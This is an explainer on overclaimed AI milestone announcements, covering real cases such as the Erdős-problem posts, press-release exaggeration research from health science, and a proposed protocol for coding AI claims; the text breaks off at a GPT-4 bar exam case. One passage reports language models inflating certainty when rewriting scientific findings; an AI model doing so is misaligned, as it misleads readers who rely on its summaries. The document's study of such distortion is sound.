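# Overclaimed AI milestone announcements and their effect on forecasting and policy

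## What is an overclaimed AI milestone?

An overclaimed AI milestone is an announcement that an artificial intelligence system has reached some landmark, such as matching an expert's score on an exam or solving a known open problem in mathematics, worded more strongly than the evidence supports. AI companies, universities and news outlets often announce milestones, and most readers, including investors, officials, forecasters and people choosing a chatbot, never open the technical paper. Some announcements turn out to be badly exaggerated, while others sound like hype but turn out to be right, so readers can be too skeptical as well as too trusting.

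A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do something at a certain level under certain conditions. A milestone is a capability that people treat as a landmark. An overclaim is a capability claim stronger than the evidence available to the claimant supports, whether or not the claimant meant to mislead anyone. The conditions are part of the claim, though they are easy to overlook. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

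### Where the claims come from

Most claims start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Developers usually publish their scores in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model and covers its abilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, also keeps a web page of short summaries, where it refers readers to the cards for the full results. Academic researchers more often put out a preprint, a paper they post online before other scientists have reviewed it.

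The baseline document is the one that gives the fullest technical account of the evidence. The claim chain starts there and continues through the announcement, executives' posts and news coverage to policy documents, and the wording can change at each step.

A comparator is whatever the claimant measures the result against, such as people, older models or rival systems. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and computing time that testers use to get the best performance out of a model, and changing it can change the score even if the model stays the same. Chan's 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, which had written out its reasoning before answering, next to scores for rival models that had not. GPT-4o got 87.2% under the rivals' conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026)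 argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

Single benchmarks become too easy after a while, so the research group Epoch AI combines the results of 41 of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model scores higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

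### One exam result in five wordings

In an invented example, a company gives its language model 500 multiple-choice questions from past papers of a licensing exam for lawyers, and the model answers 360 (72%) correctly. A full report would cover the model's version, the questions, the prompt, the number of attempts, any access to the web and the rule for marking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly lists what evaluation reports should document, including system version, task, elicitation procedure and success criteria. All that is too long for a headline, so people shorten it. Here are five shorter versions, each making a stronger claim than the one before.

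1. **"The model scores 72% on the bar exam."** This adds the rest of the exam. The real exam, let us say, also has essays, which the company never gave to the model. Even for multiple-choice questions there is a margin: if the 500 are a random draw from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 76%. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, add further sources of error. They write a model's observed score as its true ability plus separate terms for the phrasing of the question, the settings and the context, plus random error. Asking more questions of the same kind shrinks the random error and can leave the rest untouched.

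2. **"The model beats the average candidate."** This adds a comparator. Suppose that human candidates averaged 70%. The model's lead is then ten questions in 500, well inside the margin, and the candidates include everyone who went on to fail. Companies make the same move with rival models when they call a product "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, points out that a higher mean score shows only that a model ranks first on average, while readers may also assume that the lead is large, that the model wins on most tasks and that the ranking is stable.

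3. **"The model understands the law as well as a qualified lawyer."** This adds an ability behind the score. A person who gets 72% has probably picked up a good deal else on the way through law school. A model may not have, so the step from score to understanding needs an argument of its own. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the more abstract the conclusion drawn from a benchmark, the more evidence it takes to support it.

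4. **"The model outperforms lawyers."** This adds the job. The company tested no practising lawyers and no legal work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on this very example: a lawyer's job is not "to answer bar exam questions all day".

5. **"AI now outperforms professionals."** This adds every other AI system and every other profession. It also makes the comparator too vague to check. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against population labels as loose as "users" or "workers", since nobody can tell from them how far a finding generalises, and "professionals" is no better.

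The 72% figure remains accurate from start to finish, and nobody made up a number.

Something similar happened in October 2025 with the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten of them that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that solved the problems. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

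### What an overclaim is not

People can overclaim without knowing that their statement is false or intending to deceive anyone. Chan thinks that exaggeration in AI press releases need not be deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs, and harder still for rival models that their owners update without notice. After the Erdős episode, the researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts, according to The Decoder. They seem to have got carried away, but an investor who acted on the posts would have been no better off than if they had lied.

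An overclaim differs from a false result, in which the evidence itself is wrong. For example, Anthropic corrected some evaluation numbers in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 after publication. Anyone who had accurately quoted the old numbers was mistaken but had not overclaimed, because their wording matched the best evidence available at the time.

An overclaimed milestone overstates what an AI system can already do, whereas a failed prediction is about the future. The prediction "AI will pass the bar exam by next summer" may be rash, but it doesn't claim that any system can pass today, and people can score it when summer comes.

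General enthusiasm, such as "an incredible moment for the field", is too vague to be an overclaim. It specifies no task, level of performance or point of comparison, so no evidence could contradict it. Announcements often mix enthusiasm and testable claims in the same paragraph, and readers have to pick out the sentences that could be false.

### Two tests

The evidence test is whether the statement exceeds the claimant's own evidence. Anyone with the baseline document can apply it on the day of the announcement by checking each part of the statement (system, task, conditions, comparator) against that document. Oh makes the related point that state-of-the-art claims can be reworded to match the evidence without new experiments. Because a company may hold evidence it has not published, an outsider can show that a claim exceeds the published record but has to infer whether it exceeds all the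 evidence the company has. Researchers can also grade the gap between claim and evidence with a claim-strength scale, which orders wordings from weakest to strongest.

A claimed capability passes the re-evaluation test if someone other than the claimant tests for it and finds it. Re-evaluation takes time, money and access to the model, and sometimes the right version is no longer available to outsiders. A negative result can also be ambiguous, because an outside team that uses worse prompts or an older version may miss an ability that is there.

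An exaggerated claim can be about a real capability, so the two tests can give different results, as the cases in this table show. People tend to treat them as a single test.

| | Capability survives re-evaluation | Capability does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement stays within the evidence** | OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture (May 2026) | Google's benchmark claims for PaLM (a loose fit) |
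| **Statement exceeds the evidence** | Anthropic's launch claims for Claude 3 Opus (2024) | "GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems" (October 2025) |

The unit distance problem, also due to Erdős, is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that certain grid arrangements were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this, and that outside mathematicians had checked the proof. Those mathematicians also wrote a companion paper with a streamlined version. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), they obtained an exponent larger by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The tiny size of this improvement doesn't weaken OpenAI's claim, because any fixed increase above zero refutes the conjecture.

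Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus exaggerated a capability that seems to have been real. It described the model as "leading the frontier of general intelligence", but compared it with GPT-4 using figures that were a year old. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Yet Chan, who had used all of these models, thought Opus was probably slightly better than anything in the GPT-4 family. This classification is tentative because it relies on one expert's impression.

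A carefully reported result can make a model look much more capable than it is, even though nobody has overclaimed. Suppose the company in the invented law exam example reports its 72% with every condition attached. An outside team then writes 500 new questions of equal difficulty, and the model scores 55%. A likely cause is data contamination, meaning that the old exam papers were in the model's training data without the company's knowledge and inflated the first score.

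Google's language model PaLM is a real but less clear-cut example. Google said that PaLM outperformed the publicly available models on many language tasks, and it did score 69.6% on MMLU, against 65% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. But Chan reports a general view that PaLM was the worse model for most uses, partly because it often did worse when prompted to reason step by step. Google's narrow claim about benchmarks still holds, but most readers would have wrongly concluded from it that PaLM was generally the better model.

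The Erdős posts failed both tests in October 2025. Seven months later, an AI system settled a famous open question of Erdős's, the unit distance problem, and Smithsonian Magazine noted that Bloom was among the mathematicians who reviewed the result. Weil's sentence about GPT-5 is still false, but a reader who took the October embarrassment as proof that AI could not do original mathematics would have had to drop that conclusion when the new result came out. The re-evaluation test therefore needs a named system and a date.

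### The mirror error

An underclaim is a statement about AI capability that is weaker than the available evidence supports. Bowman introduced the term, "for lack of a better" one, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), after noticing that language researchers weary of hype had begun to describe the best systems as less capable than they were. Bowman observes that overclaims are usually about one's own work, while underclaims often play down someone else's.

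Leaving out test conditions can understate what AI can do as easily as overstate it. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, with no tools and no reasoning mode. The abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". They add that a newer model might also fail. The old test leaves the general claim unsupported, but showing that AI can diagnose patients would take better evidence. Developers can also understate their own results. Chan argues that OpenAI chose an overly strict statistical correction when it reported that GPT-4 gave no significant help with designing bioweapons.

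Both errors cause harm when people base decisions on them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that companies put benchmark scores in press releases and that people cite them in regulatory filings. A legal-aid director who has read that AI now outperforms professionals might let the model advise tenants without review, and some could lose their homes on bad advice. Another director who has read that AI fails at legal reasoning, based on a test of a model two generations old, might turn away hundreds of people whom a supervised system could have helped. Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for having to decide about a technology before strong evidence exists, which risks either useless rules or serious harm.

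Bowman argues that underclaiming can easily backfire, even if it discourages reckless use. A company that sees a system working well every day has little reason to trust researchers who call it incapable, and will be less inclined to listen when the same researchers correctly warn that the system is doing harm.

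## How did health researchers measure exaggeration in press releases?

The best data on how exaggeration gets into the news come from medicine, where researchers have spent more than a decade comparing press releases with the papers behind them. Earlier studies often rated releases without reading the papers. One team judged 29% of 200 medical releases to be exaggerated, but couldn't tell how much of the exaggeration was already in the papers. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, avoided this problem by using each paper as the baseline and scoring the press release and news stories against it.

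### The scales

Researchers, most of them at Cardiff University, gathered 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities had issued in 2011 about health-related studies. They also found the peer-reviewed paper behind each release and 668 related news stories. They rated the strength of claims on three scales, one for each kind of exaggeration, and counted a release or story as exaggerated if it scored higher than the paper on a given scale.

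The advice scale has four levels: no advice, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the reader (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the reader or the public. Coders recorded the strongest advice in each text. If a paper recommends that doctors offer a blood test and the press release tells readers to get one, the release scores one level higher than the paper.

The causal scale is for correlational studies, in which researchers observe people without assigning them to do anything. If wine drinkers get more cancer, wine may be the cause, but perhaps wine drinkers also smoke more. The scale has seven levels, here with the team's own examples where they gave one:

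1. no statement about a relationship, which makes comparison impossible
2. a statement that there is no relationship
3. correlational: "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates"
4. ambiguous: "drinking wine linked to cancer risk"
5. conditionally causal: "drinking wine might increase cancer risk"
6. can cause: "drinking wine can increase cancer risk"
7. unconditionally causal: "drinking wine increases cancer risk"

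Coders scored only the headline and first two sentences of press releases and news stories, because the main claim nearly always appeared there. For papers, they used the abstract and discussion. When a text worded a claim both strongly and weakly, they scored the stronger wording. A caveat later in the text did not lower the score, and the team recorded caveats separately.

Coders used the third scale for research on animals, cells or computer simulations, to record whether the text presented the findings as being about humans. A release on a study of pregnant mice could describe the findings as explicitly about mice, implicitly about humans ("a pregnant mother's stress level") or explicitly about humans ("a pregnant woman's stress"). In the papers, coders looked for any statement about human relevance.

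Each paper, together with its press release and news stories, took three to four hours to code. To check that the scores didn't depend on who was coding, a second person coded 27% of the releases and papers and 21% of the news stories. The two coders agreed 91% of the time. Because some of that agreement would have happened by chance, the team also reported kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa is 0 for coders who do no better than chance and 1 for coders who always agree, and here it averaged 0.88. For example, if chance alone would produce 25% agreement, kappa is (0.91 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.88. A high kappa means that the coders read the rules in the same way, which can happen even if the rules are bad.

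A single release could lead to as many as ten stories, and journalists who work from the same text tend to write similar things. Treating their stories as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The team therefore used generalised estimating equations, a regression method that estimates how alike the stories from one release are and weights them accordingly. For example, four stories with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent stories, while four that always agree count as one.

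### What the 2014 study found

About a third of the relevant releases exaggerated causal claims, and the rates for advice and animal research were a little higher. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the release did. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated, after any other release | Odds ratio |
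|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% (33–46%) | 58% (48–68%) | 17% (10–24%) | 6.5 (3.5–12) |
| Causal claims | 33% (26–40%) | 81% (70–93%) | 18% (9–27%) | 20 (7.6–51) |
| Animals to humans | 36% (28–46%) | 86% (77–95%) | 10% (0–19%) | 56 (15–211) |

The percentages for releases are based on subsets of the 462. The 40%, for instance, is 85 of the 213 releases for which the paper, the release or the news contained any advice.

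An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. For advice, the odds that a story exaggerated were 58 to 42, or 1.38, after an exaggerated release, and 17 to 83, or 0.205, after any other. Dividing the first by the second gives about 6.7. The published model gives 6.5, and rounding in the two percentages is enough to explain the difference. Exaggeration was 3.4 times as likely after an exaggerated release (58% against 17%), not 6.5 times as likely. The gap between an odds ratio and the plain ratio grows as an outcome becomes more common, which is partly why the figure for animal research is so large. That figure is also the least certain, since it comes from only 48 releases.

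For causal claims, roughly 70% of the exaggerated news stories followed a release that was already exaggerated. In total, 92 stories followed exaggerated releases and 169 followed the others. Applying exaggeration rates of 81% and 18% to these counts gives about 75 and 30 exaggerated stories. The estimate is rough because it applies model-adjusted percentages to raw story counts, which ignores clustering. Better releases would have prevented less than 70% of the exaggeration if, as is likely, some of the 92 stories would have been exaggerated anyway. If 18% of them had been, the preventable share falls to about 55%.

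Even that assumes the releases caused the difference, which an observational study can't establish. Some findings may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist would both overstate them even if neither had read the other's work. Still, journalists rely heavily on press releases, and it would be surprising if the wording had no influence.

Sumner and colleagues think that scientists bear most of the responsibility for the exaggeration, rather than press officers or journalists, because scientists usually help to draft university press releases and approve them before they go out.

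### Does exaggeration get more coverage?

The Cardiff team expected exaggerated press releases to get more news coverage, but none of the differences it found was statistically significant. Among releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the rest. The gap was also seven percentage points for exaggerated advice and for exaggerated claims from animal research. The confidence interval for causal claims runs from 9 points fewer to 22 points more, which rules out a huge advantage but not one of ten points.

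Later evidence on whether exaggeration increases news coverage is mixed. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, again found no significant effect. They also describe a Dutch study of 129 releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news (interval 1.02 to 2.04). In an experiment they cite, trainee journalists chose between press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices. The trainees said they mostly went by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

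### Journals, and a failed replication for advice

In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) applied the same procedure to 534 press releases issued in 2011 by scientific journals such as *The Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*. The rates of exaggeration were lower than in university press releases, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. Scientists tend to have less say over a journal's press release than over their university's, so these results count against the idea that scientists restrain press officers. The team suspects that universities exaggerate more because they feel more pressure to compete.

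Exaggeration in press releases was again associated with exaggeration in the news, with an odds ratio of 10.9 (3.9 to 30.1) for causal claims and a weaker 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) for advice. When the team pooled the journal and university releases, only about one in seven had a caveat about causation. News stories included such a caveat 46% of the time if the release had one, compared with 10% if it did not.

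The 2019 replication by Bratton and colleagues examined releases from the same 20 universities in 2014 and 2015, this time with two people coding everything. Stories exaggerated causal claims 82% of the time when the release had exaggerated them and 16% when it had not, almost the same as in the original study. The replication did not find this link for advice, which stories exaggerated 49% of the time when the release had done so and 60% when it had not.

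The advice scale probably mismeasured exaggeration. Suppose a study links chocolate to a lower risk of some disease, and a press officer adds a line telling people not to overindulge. The release counts as exaggerated because the paper gave no such advice, even though the added line makes the release more cautious. Coders could agree perfectly on cases like this without measuring exaggeration. The causal scale has less of this problem, because "causes" is a stronger claim than "linked to" for any reader.

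### The randomised trial

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment to test whether changing the wording of press releases changes the wording of the news. Nine UK press offices sent them 312 health releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested edits to bring the headline and main claim into line with the evidence, such as changing "increases" to "may increase" for a correlational study. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and a control group got a trivial change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could accept, edit or reject any of these changes. Two researchers who didn't know which group a release was in then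 coded the 2,257 news items that followed.

The trial has two sets of results. The intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as the researchers assigned them, whether or not the press offices followed the suggestions. The as-treated analysis compares releases by their final wording, regardless of assignment.

| Share of news items | Intention-to-treat | As-treated |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
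| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% v 60% | 67% v 39% |
| Included a statement about causality | 15% v 10% | 20% v under 1% |

The two columns differ so much because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many press officers, including some in the control group, had already written cautious drafts, and others rejected the suggested wording. Among releases on observational studies, 91% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups that received the wording suggestions, compared with 82% in the groups that did not. Even if the as-treated gap of 28 points were entirely cause and effect, this nine-point difference in releases would change the news by only about 0.09 × 28 = 2.5 points. The trial found a difference of two points between the randomised groups, which fits a strong effect of wording, but the interval also includes no effect.

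Only the intention-to-treat column compares randomised groups, so only it can show that the suggestions caused a change. Of its three differences, only the one for headlines was statistically significant. It came from the group given both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group given only the wording suggestion. The as-treated column reflects the releases journalists actually received, but cautious releases may differ from bold ones in other ways, such as the kind of study or the habits of the press office. This seems less of a problem for statements about causality, because hardly any journalist included one unless the release did, and it is hard to think of a hidden factor that would produce such a strong pattern.

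More cautious wording did not detectably reduce news coverage. In the intention-to-treat analysis, 55% of releases made the news with or without the wording suggestions. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the overlap that could hide a benefit could also hide a loss of coverage, but the as-treated comparison showed no significant loss either. Releases with a statement about causality got more coverage than those without one, 66% against 52%.

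### Did press releases get better?

The 2014 study attracted a lot of attention from press officers. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the six months after the 2014 study's publication with releases from the same months a year earlier. The share that overstated causation fell from 28% (16 to 45%) to 13% (6 to 25%).

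The improvement can't confidently be credited to the study, because there was no comparison group and the sample was only 98 releases. The rate in the 2011 releases, on a similar scale, was 19%, so 2014 may just have been a bad year. The trial offers some independent evidence that the improvement was real, because the drafts that press offices sent to Adams's team, before the team suggested changes, were already more cautious than releases from the same offices in 2014 and 2015. But offices that volunteer for a trial about careful wording are probably more careful than most.

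The 2020 study used a coarser scale because earlier research had found that readers don't consistently rank "might cause" above "linked to" or "associated with", though they do see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger. Changing "associated with" to "might increase" moves a release up two levels on the original scale, but most readers wouldn't see the claim as stronger. This is one reason to be somewhat wary of the exact percentages in this literature, though the link between releases and news holds on either scale.

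### When the paper itself exaggerates

All these rates measure only exaggeration beyond the paper, so a press release that accurately repeats the scientists' own overstatement isn't counted as exaggerated. Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of the papers with correlational evidence in their 2020 study already made causal claims, and they had to leave those papers out of the main analysis.

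Medical researchers use the term "spin" for reporting that makes findings look better than they are. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin. Among the reports that examined clinical trials, the median share of trials with spin in the main text was 57%, but estimates ranged from 19% to 100%, depending on the trials and the definition of spin. Researchers have also found spin in papers on medical AI.

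This method can also overcount exaggeration, because some papers are too cautious and a bolder press release may be closer to the truth. The Cardiff team did not try to judge which papers these were, since they were not experts in every field. They assumed that the pressure to publish pushes most authors to claim at least as much as they can justify. If so, the true rate of exaggeration is higher than the measured one. The assumption is plausible for academic papers but would need checking anywhere the incentives differ.

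### Getting computers to do the coding

The journal study alone took about 700 days of work before anyone could analyse the results, so researchers have tried to automate the coding.

The easiest approach is to count words. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, gave two points to words such as "increases" and "prevents", one to words such as "suggests" and "risk", and none to words such as "associated", then averaged the points in each text. They reported that 64% of 61 press releases about a brain disease linked to head injuries used stronger causal language than the paper's abstract. But the list omits "may" and "might", so "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" both score 1.5. The Cardiff scale was designed to detect that difference. The release with the highest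 "severe spin" score contained only one causal word.

In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to classify sentences by how strongly they claimed causation, then ran them on 16,431 pairs of papers and press releases from 2008 to 2020. They found that 22% of the releases claimed causation where the paper reported only correlation, and that this share fell slightly over the years. Universities exaggerated 1.5 times as often as journals, close to the ratio in the hand-coded British samples (33% for universities and 21% for journals).

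An average over thousands of releases can be about right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, tested the individual verdicts using 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts from the Cardiff team's hand-coded data. The release made a stronger claim than the abstract in 144 pairs (22%) and a weaker one in 113 (17%). Studies that count only exaggeration can miss this underclaiming.

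Wright and Augenstein's best system scored the release and the abstract separately, then compared the results, and reached a macro-F1 of 61 out of 100. For each possible answer (stronger, weaker, the same), F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over the three answers. A program that always answered "the same" would be right 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 25. A model asked to judge each pair directly reached 47. The systems had the most trouble telling direct causal claims from hedged ones, and the researchers advise caution about using them in practice.

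Newer language models need less training, but their results depend on the question they are given. MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype* reports that Jingyi Qiu, a PhD student at the University of Michigan, first asked a model to rate how far a paper's abstract overstated its findings, and that this failed. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had more success with an easier question. They showed GPT-5.4 mini two versions of a text and asked which expressed more certainty, then swapped the order and asked again. The model's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average judgement of human readers, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual reader. The 129 readers often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Cardiff coders' 0.88 is a different statistic, but the contrast suggests how much a written scale helps.

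Small models can also detect a narrower kind of spin called outcome switching, in which researchers report a different outcome from the one their trial set out to measure. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) used open models to classify whether pairs of outcomes matched. The combined vote of three models was correct 90% of the time, with an F1 of 0.78. Older, specially trained models had F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90, but on a version of the data that still contained duplicates. None of the new models had more than 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the best current systems may well do better.

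Language models can also add exaggeration. When Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite scientific findings as newspaper copy, between 44% and 75% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty. Across all their rewriting tasks, most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In a separate study of 4,900 chatbot summaries, reported in Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, the chatbots were five times as likely as human experts to overgeneralise, and asking them to be accurate made them overgeneralise more. A press officer who has a chatbot edit a careful draft should probably check that it hasn't made the verbs stronger.

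*RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a system that searches the body of a paper for the evidence behind each claim and scores how far the claim goes beyond it. Its developers built it from more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence in papers from two leading AI conferences, and used peer reviewers' comments to calibrate the scores. A press release that repeats an inflated abstract word for word would pass the Cardiff test, but a system like this could flag the abstract.

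## How can the same method be applied to AI announcements?

The Cardiff team compared each press release with a peer-reviewed paper, but AI announcements often have no such paper. A company usually publishes a new model's results itself, in a technical report or system card that no journal has checked, and also writes the announcement. If it exaggerates equally in both, comparing them will not reveal the exaggeration. Some of the evidence may also be private. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's scores on 34 exams and coding tests but leaves out its size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety.

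The protocol proposed below keeps the parts of the Cardiff method that should work anywhere, such as written scales and double coding, and changes the rest. Nobody has tried it on a large sample, and a pilot would probably change some details.

### Two baselines

Coders would compare each announcement with the claimant's own technical document and, later, with an independent re-evaluation. They would report the two results separately because a single exaggeration rate wouldn't show whether a company had accurately reported a flawed test and needs better testers, or had misreported a sound test and needs better editors.

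For the evidence test, coders should compare the announcement with the technical document's methods and results. The Cardiff team used abstracts and discussions, but a company's abstract may be as inflated as its announcement. Coders should put announcements that have no technical document in a separate "no baseline" category.

For the re-evaluation test, re-evaluators should use the same version of the model on the same kind of task, with prompts and tools at least as good as the claimant's. If they fail to find the capability with worse prompts, coders should record the result as inconclusive. Re-evaluators shouldn't sell the model, a rival to it or a product built on it.

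### Five scales

The Cardiff causal scale doesn't apply to a claim such as "passes the bar exam", which isn't about causes. Five other scales cover the ways AI claims most often seem to become exaggerated. The example wordings are invented.

| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | This test: "scores 80% on a pharmacy exam" | This field: "has mastered pharmacy" | General ability: "can reason about anything" |
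| **Comparator** | Older model: "beats last year's version" | Average person: "beats the typical candidate" | Expert: "outperforms pharmacists" |
| **Autonomy** | Assisted: "helped chemists find a catalyst" | Supervised: "found a catalyst under chemists' direction" | Unaided: "found a catalyst on its own" |
| **Novelty** | Found: "located a published proof" | Reproduced: "worked out a known proof for itself" | New: "proved an open conjecture" |
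| **Readiness** | Laboratory: "spots tumours in archived scans" | Trial: "is reading scans in a trial at two hospitals" | Everyday use: "is ready for every clinic" |

An announcement scores 0 on a scale if it makes no claim of that kind. As in the Cardiff studies, coders read the headline and first two sentences and score the strongest wording. An announcement overclaims on a scale if it scores at least one level above what the methods and results support. Coders should also record an underclaim when an announcement makes a claim but scores below what the evidence supports.

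The comparator scale ranks claims by how impressive they sound to most readers, which doesn't always match how hard they are to achieve. For example, a chess program that beats last year's version has beaten something far better than any human. Coders should therefore record exactly who or what the comparator was.

They should also copy out every figure, with the people and conditions it refers to, because the levels are so coarse that "beats 90% of candidates" and "beats 60% of candidates" both score 2. A figure counts as an overclaim against the technical document if the document doesn't support it, and against the re-evaluation if the new result is lower by more than the margin of error.

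Reporting a separate overclaiming rate for each scale is safer than combining the scales. Adding the five scores together would be a mistake because one step in novelty isn't equivalent to any fixed number of steps in readiness. The share of announcements that overclaim on at least one scale can also mislead. If coders wrongly flag 5% of accurate announcements on each scale, and their errors are independent, then 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of accurate announcements would get at least one false flag.

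### Drawing the sample

Researchers should choose the announcements before anyone knows how the claims turned out. They could list every capability claim that a fixed set of companies, universities and news outlets publishes in a year, then pick from the list at random. They should save a copy of each page on the day it appears, because companies can edit their websites.

Even a long list of famous failures can't show how often AI announcements are overclaimed, because it leaves out the announcements nobody remembers. Twenty notorious overclaims would be 40% of 50 announcements but only 1% of 2,000. Adding famous successes doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio would then depend on which announcements people remember.

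The number of announcements needed depends on the expected rate *p* and the margin of error *e* that researchers will accept. For 95% confidence, the formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*².

A rate of 35% is a reasonable guess for planning because it is close to the rates in the first study of health releases. To estimate it to within 7 percentage points, researchers need 1.96² × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.07² ≈ 178 announcements. If the true rate were 50%, the worst case, they would need 196. Halving the margin to 3.5 points would require more than 700 announcements.

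These figures assume the announcements are independent, but announcements from one company probably resemble each other. Suppose the sample has nine announcements from each of 20 companies, with a correlation of 0.1 between announcements from the same company. The 180 announcements then provide only as much information as 180 / (1 + 8 × 0.1) = 100 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 9 points. For the same sample size, taking fewer announcements from each of more companies gives a smaller margin.

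A sample of 180 is also too small for most comparisons between groups. If half the announcements came from companies and half from universities, the difference between their rates would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

At the Cardiff pace of three to four hours for each paper and its coverage, one coder would need 540 to 720 hours to code 180 sets. The work could take more time than that because system cards are often much longer than journal papers.

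### Coding without knowing the outcome

Two people should code every announcement separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Researchers should report kappa for each scale, preferably weighted so that a two-level disagreement counts more than a one-level disagreement. The coders can practise on announcements from outside the sample and rewrite any rule they keep interpreting differently.

A coder who knows that a claim later failed re-evaluation will be tempted to read its wording as bolder than it was. A separate team should therefore look for the re-evaluations and hide the results from the coders. The coders should also score the announcement, with the company and model names blacked out, before they open the technical document. Blacking out the names won't always work, because anyone in the field will recognise some famous claims. Coders can note when that happens, and the researchers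 can repeat the analysis without those cases.

Many claims will have no re-evaluation by the deadline. The company may have withdrawn the model or kept the test questions private, or nobody may have tried to check. Researchers shouldn't count these claims as accurate, but dropping them could also bias the results. If people mostly retest claims that look suspicious, the failure rate among retested claims will be higher than the rate among all claims.

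The best option is to report a range. Suppose outsiders have re-evaluated 100 of the 180 claims within a year, and 35 have failed. The failure rate is 35% among the checked claims. Among all 180, it could be from 19%, if every unchecked claim is sound, to 64%, if none is. Researchers could look again after three years, when the range will probably be narrower.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and its score on the bar exam, the licensing exam for US lawyers, was one of the most famous results of the launch. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the case is unusually well documented. It can only illustrate the coding, because everyone involved already knows the outcome.

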